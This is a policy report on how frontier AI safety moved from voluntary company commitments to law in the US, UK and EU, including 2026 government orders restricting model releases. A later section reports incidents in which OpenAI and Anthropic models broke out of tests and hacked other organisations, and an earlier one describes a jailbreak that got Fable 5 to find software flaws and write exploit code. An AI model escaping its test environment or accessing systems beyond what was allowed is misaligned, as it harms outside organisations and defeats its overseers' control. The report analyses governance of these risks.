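In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team new models for misuse and national security risks, to share information about dangers with governments and one another, to protect unreleased weights from thieves and insiders, and to reward people who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated content, publish each model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

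In the text that the White House (2023) published in September, promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the best model the company had already made. A company could therefore release any number of slightly weaker models without testing them. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

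Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had disclosed by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them for each company from its own public documents. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

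Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company was careless, because companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and some signatories mostly didn't develop their own models. But the White House had not set up any way to check, so outsiders could not tell whether a company was neglecting security or just keeping the details private.

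It is also hard to know how much the promises changed what companies did. Outside experts tested GPT-4 for OpenAI months before the company promised the White House it would do such testing, so its high score may partly reflect what it was already doing.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) listed nine practices that a good policy might contain. The government had gathered them from companies and researchers, and said it was not requiring any of them. Six came from the White House commitments. The others were monitoring for misuse, control of training data, and "responsible capability scaling", the British name for the if-then approach in company frameworks.

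Under the demanding British version of capability scaling, a company would define each threshold by observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had passed it. The company would also set lower "buffer" thresholds as a warning, prepare to pause if the promised safeguards were missing, and let outsiders verify its work. Few company frameworks have since met the standard for defining thresholds, because most rely on vague words such as "significantly".

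At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies each pledged to publish a framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also pledged not to develop or release any model they could not keep below it.

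Many signatories missed the deadline, and ten months later, in December 2025, eight of the by then twenty signatories still had no published framework. Anthropic had published one well before Seoul, but it dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026, and the Seoul text gave nobody the power to object.

### What the testing institutes do

Britain and the United States both set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

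In a typical test, the developer gives the institute early access to a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers will get. Government scientists ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, have it attempt hacking tasks on practice systems, and compare the results with those of earlier models. Another team tries to get past the safeguards. The institute then tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to change anything before launch.

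Government testers may be allowed to use classified information that a company can't see, for example about nuclear weapons. But the institutes have depended on companies to give them access, and neither institute can block a release.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to look for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to assess foreign models. Both institutes kept testing for misuse, because this work suits a security agency at least as well as a safety institute. LawAI, which researches AI law, reports that Germany has also established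 an AI Security Institute.

### The duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the model's risks.

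Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. The relevant part here is the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that refuse must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. Most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

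Signatories to the code write a framework and, before putting a model on the market, send the Commission's AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. They also report serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, they have two days to do so if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. Each company must set a security goal for its models. The measures for meeting it include protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders, according to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025).

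California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and must publish a report on its tests and safeguards with each new model. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and it may not punish employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, applies from January 2027.

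| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models offered in the EU | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same developers as in California |
| Main documents | Framework and model reports, mainly for the AI Office | Public framework and a public report on each new model | Public framework and reports, much as in California |
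| Reporting incidents | Two or five days in the cases above; longer for some other harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU can fine a big company far more than California can. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is about half an hour of that developer's turnover. The EU's €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of any larger turnover is more.

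The Commission could not use its powers over these models until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Until then, its AI Office held compliance talks with providers. The Commission can now demand documents, access a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to provide information, wherever the company is based.

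The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers over general-purpose models well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. In July 2026, the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act but left these powers unchanged.

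### Rules that began as company practice

Much of this law codifies what some companies were already doing. The EU code and SB 53 call for frameworks like the ones companies had been publishing since 2023. The reports developers must now write for each model resemble the system cards OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing. Rules on guarding weights go back to the White House commitments, and companies had begun to limit access to weights before any law required it.

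Governments added measures that companies had little reason to impose on themselves, such as fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and fines. The EU code is also stricter than some company policies because it expects signatories to address insider threats, which Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covered only in part. In 2025 CSET called the code's safety and security chapter a minimum standard that might shape what other countries expect of developers.

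### The US framework for access before release

The Trump administration cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and generally opposed new regulation. It reconsidered after Anthropic revealed in April 2026 how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

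Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Access would come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so it could start well before a public launch. The government would also help choose those partners. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, so the order shifted US model testing further towards the security agencies.

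The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute, either existing or new, and ten days later his administration used an existing one.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only selected Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States (Kahn, 2026) and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone.

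The government acted because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the administration's, which was given by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the method could help someone get a cyberweapon working, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and resorted to export controls when it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that officials had also tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

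Anthropic thought the danger was minor. The jailbreak had got Fable 5 to point out a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. This marginal-risk argument is a good one for those particular flaws, but it applies less well to the next jailbreak. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so the case for selling it depended on the safeguards, and outsiders had got past one of them within days.

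The order's legal basis was less clear than its effect. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably relied on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Officials had used export law to block chip sales, but never to control access to a model. The theory fits model weights best, yet Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to some remote access. Another problem, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, is that a model's dangerous answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and the department itself says that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it.

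Anthropic and the government settled the matter without a court ruling. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

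Anthropic promised at the same time to give government officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about important jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for their tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began working on a common way to grade jailbreaks, which did not exist when Anthropic and the government argued in June. The draft grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people could find it.

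### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

OpenAI had shown the government GPT-5.6 before its launch. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government had asked for this arrangement, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company objected to making the arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and security workers. It cooperated because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

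Later that month, officials decided which organisations could use the latest models, according to two people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases.

The denial is accurate about the law, since no statute requires a permit, but less convincing about what a company will do after watching a competitor lose two products in an evening. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument from the left. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also called the result a licensing system in disguise, and complained that the government had justified the export controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of company-by-company decisions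 made without clear rules.

Many of the critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. Days before the order, Amodei had called for such a power, together with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but wants compulsory disclosure, court review, and a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

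Anthropic had particular reason to want such protection. It was already fighting the Defense Department in court over an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Amazon's finding was real, so these facts don't show that the order was retaliation. But without published criteria, nobody can check whether officials would have treated a company they liked the same way.

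The framework was reportedly complete in early August, but it has not settled the question because the administration declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether a participating company could also share its models with other governments. If companies cannot, the British institute could lose some of the early access its tests depend on.

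### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission may soon give the EU's rules their first serious test. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their models broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

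The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act covered such tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

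A broad exemption would leave out some of the times when a model is most dangerous. A thief can steal the weights before launch, and OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face without a customer's involvement. California covers part of this gap by asking for summaries of the risks from internal use. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants further measures, including compulsory incident reports, the power to investigate serious cases, and a better view of how companies use their models internally. The 2026 incidents support these proposals. Anthropic took from January to August to find one of its own incidents, and an investigator with access to the records might have found it sooner.

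### Durable practice or weak rules made permanent

A law can keep a practice going after the people who started it have left or changed their minds. In California, a new chief executive of a large developer can no longer drop its framework just because it is inconvenient. The law also applies to companies that made a promise and ignored it, if they are large enough, while those that missed the Seoul deadline faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

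California's SB 53 is much weaker on what a framework must contain. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but it doesn't set the level of risk at which the company must stop. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies' frameworks low scores, and a law that mainly requires companies to follow those frameworks will not raise the scores by much. Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to remove its promise to pause in February 2026, when the law had been in force for almost two months.

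In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it. SB 53 became law partly because it required little that the leading companies weren't already doing.

The EU code has more potential to improve on company practice. Signatories agree not to proceed with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They choose the criteria themselves, much as they do in their own frameworks, but the AI Office sees their reasoning and can order changes if it finds the risks too high. Any improvement depends on the office having enough experts to challenge a company's judgment of its own model, and on its willingness to use powers it has held only since August.

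State laws may not last, either. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that called on Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal policy (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the Constitution by compelling companies to disclose information, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. SB 53 is an obvious candidate because it consists largely of disclosure duties. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state laws. Those rules could strengthen or weaken the duties.

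Writing detailed thresholds into law would also be risky, because the tests behind them go out of date so quickly. It makes more sense for the law to set duties that don't depend on such tests, such as reporting incidents and securing model weights, and to let companies revise their thresholds if someone outside the company reviews the change. California goes part of the way by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to accept those reasons.
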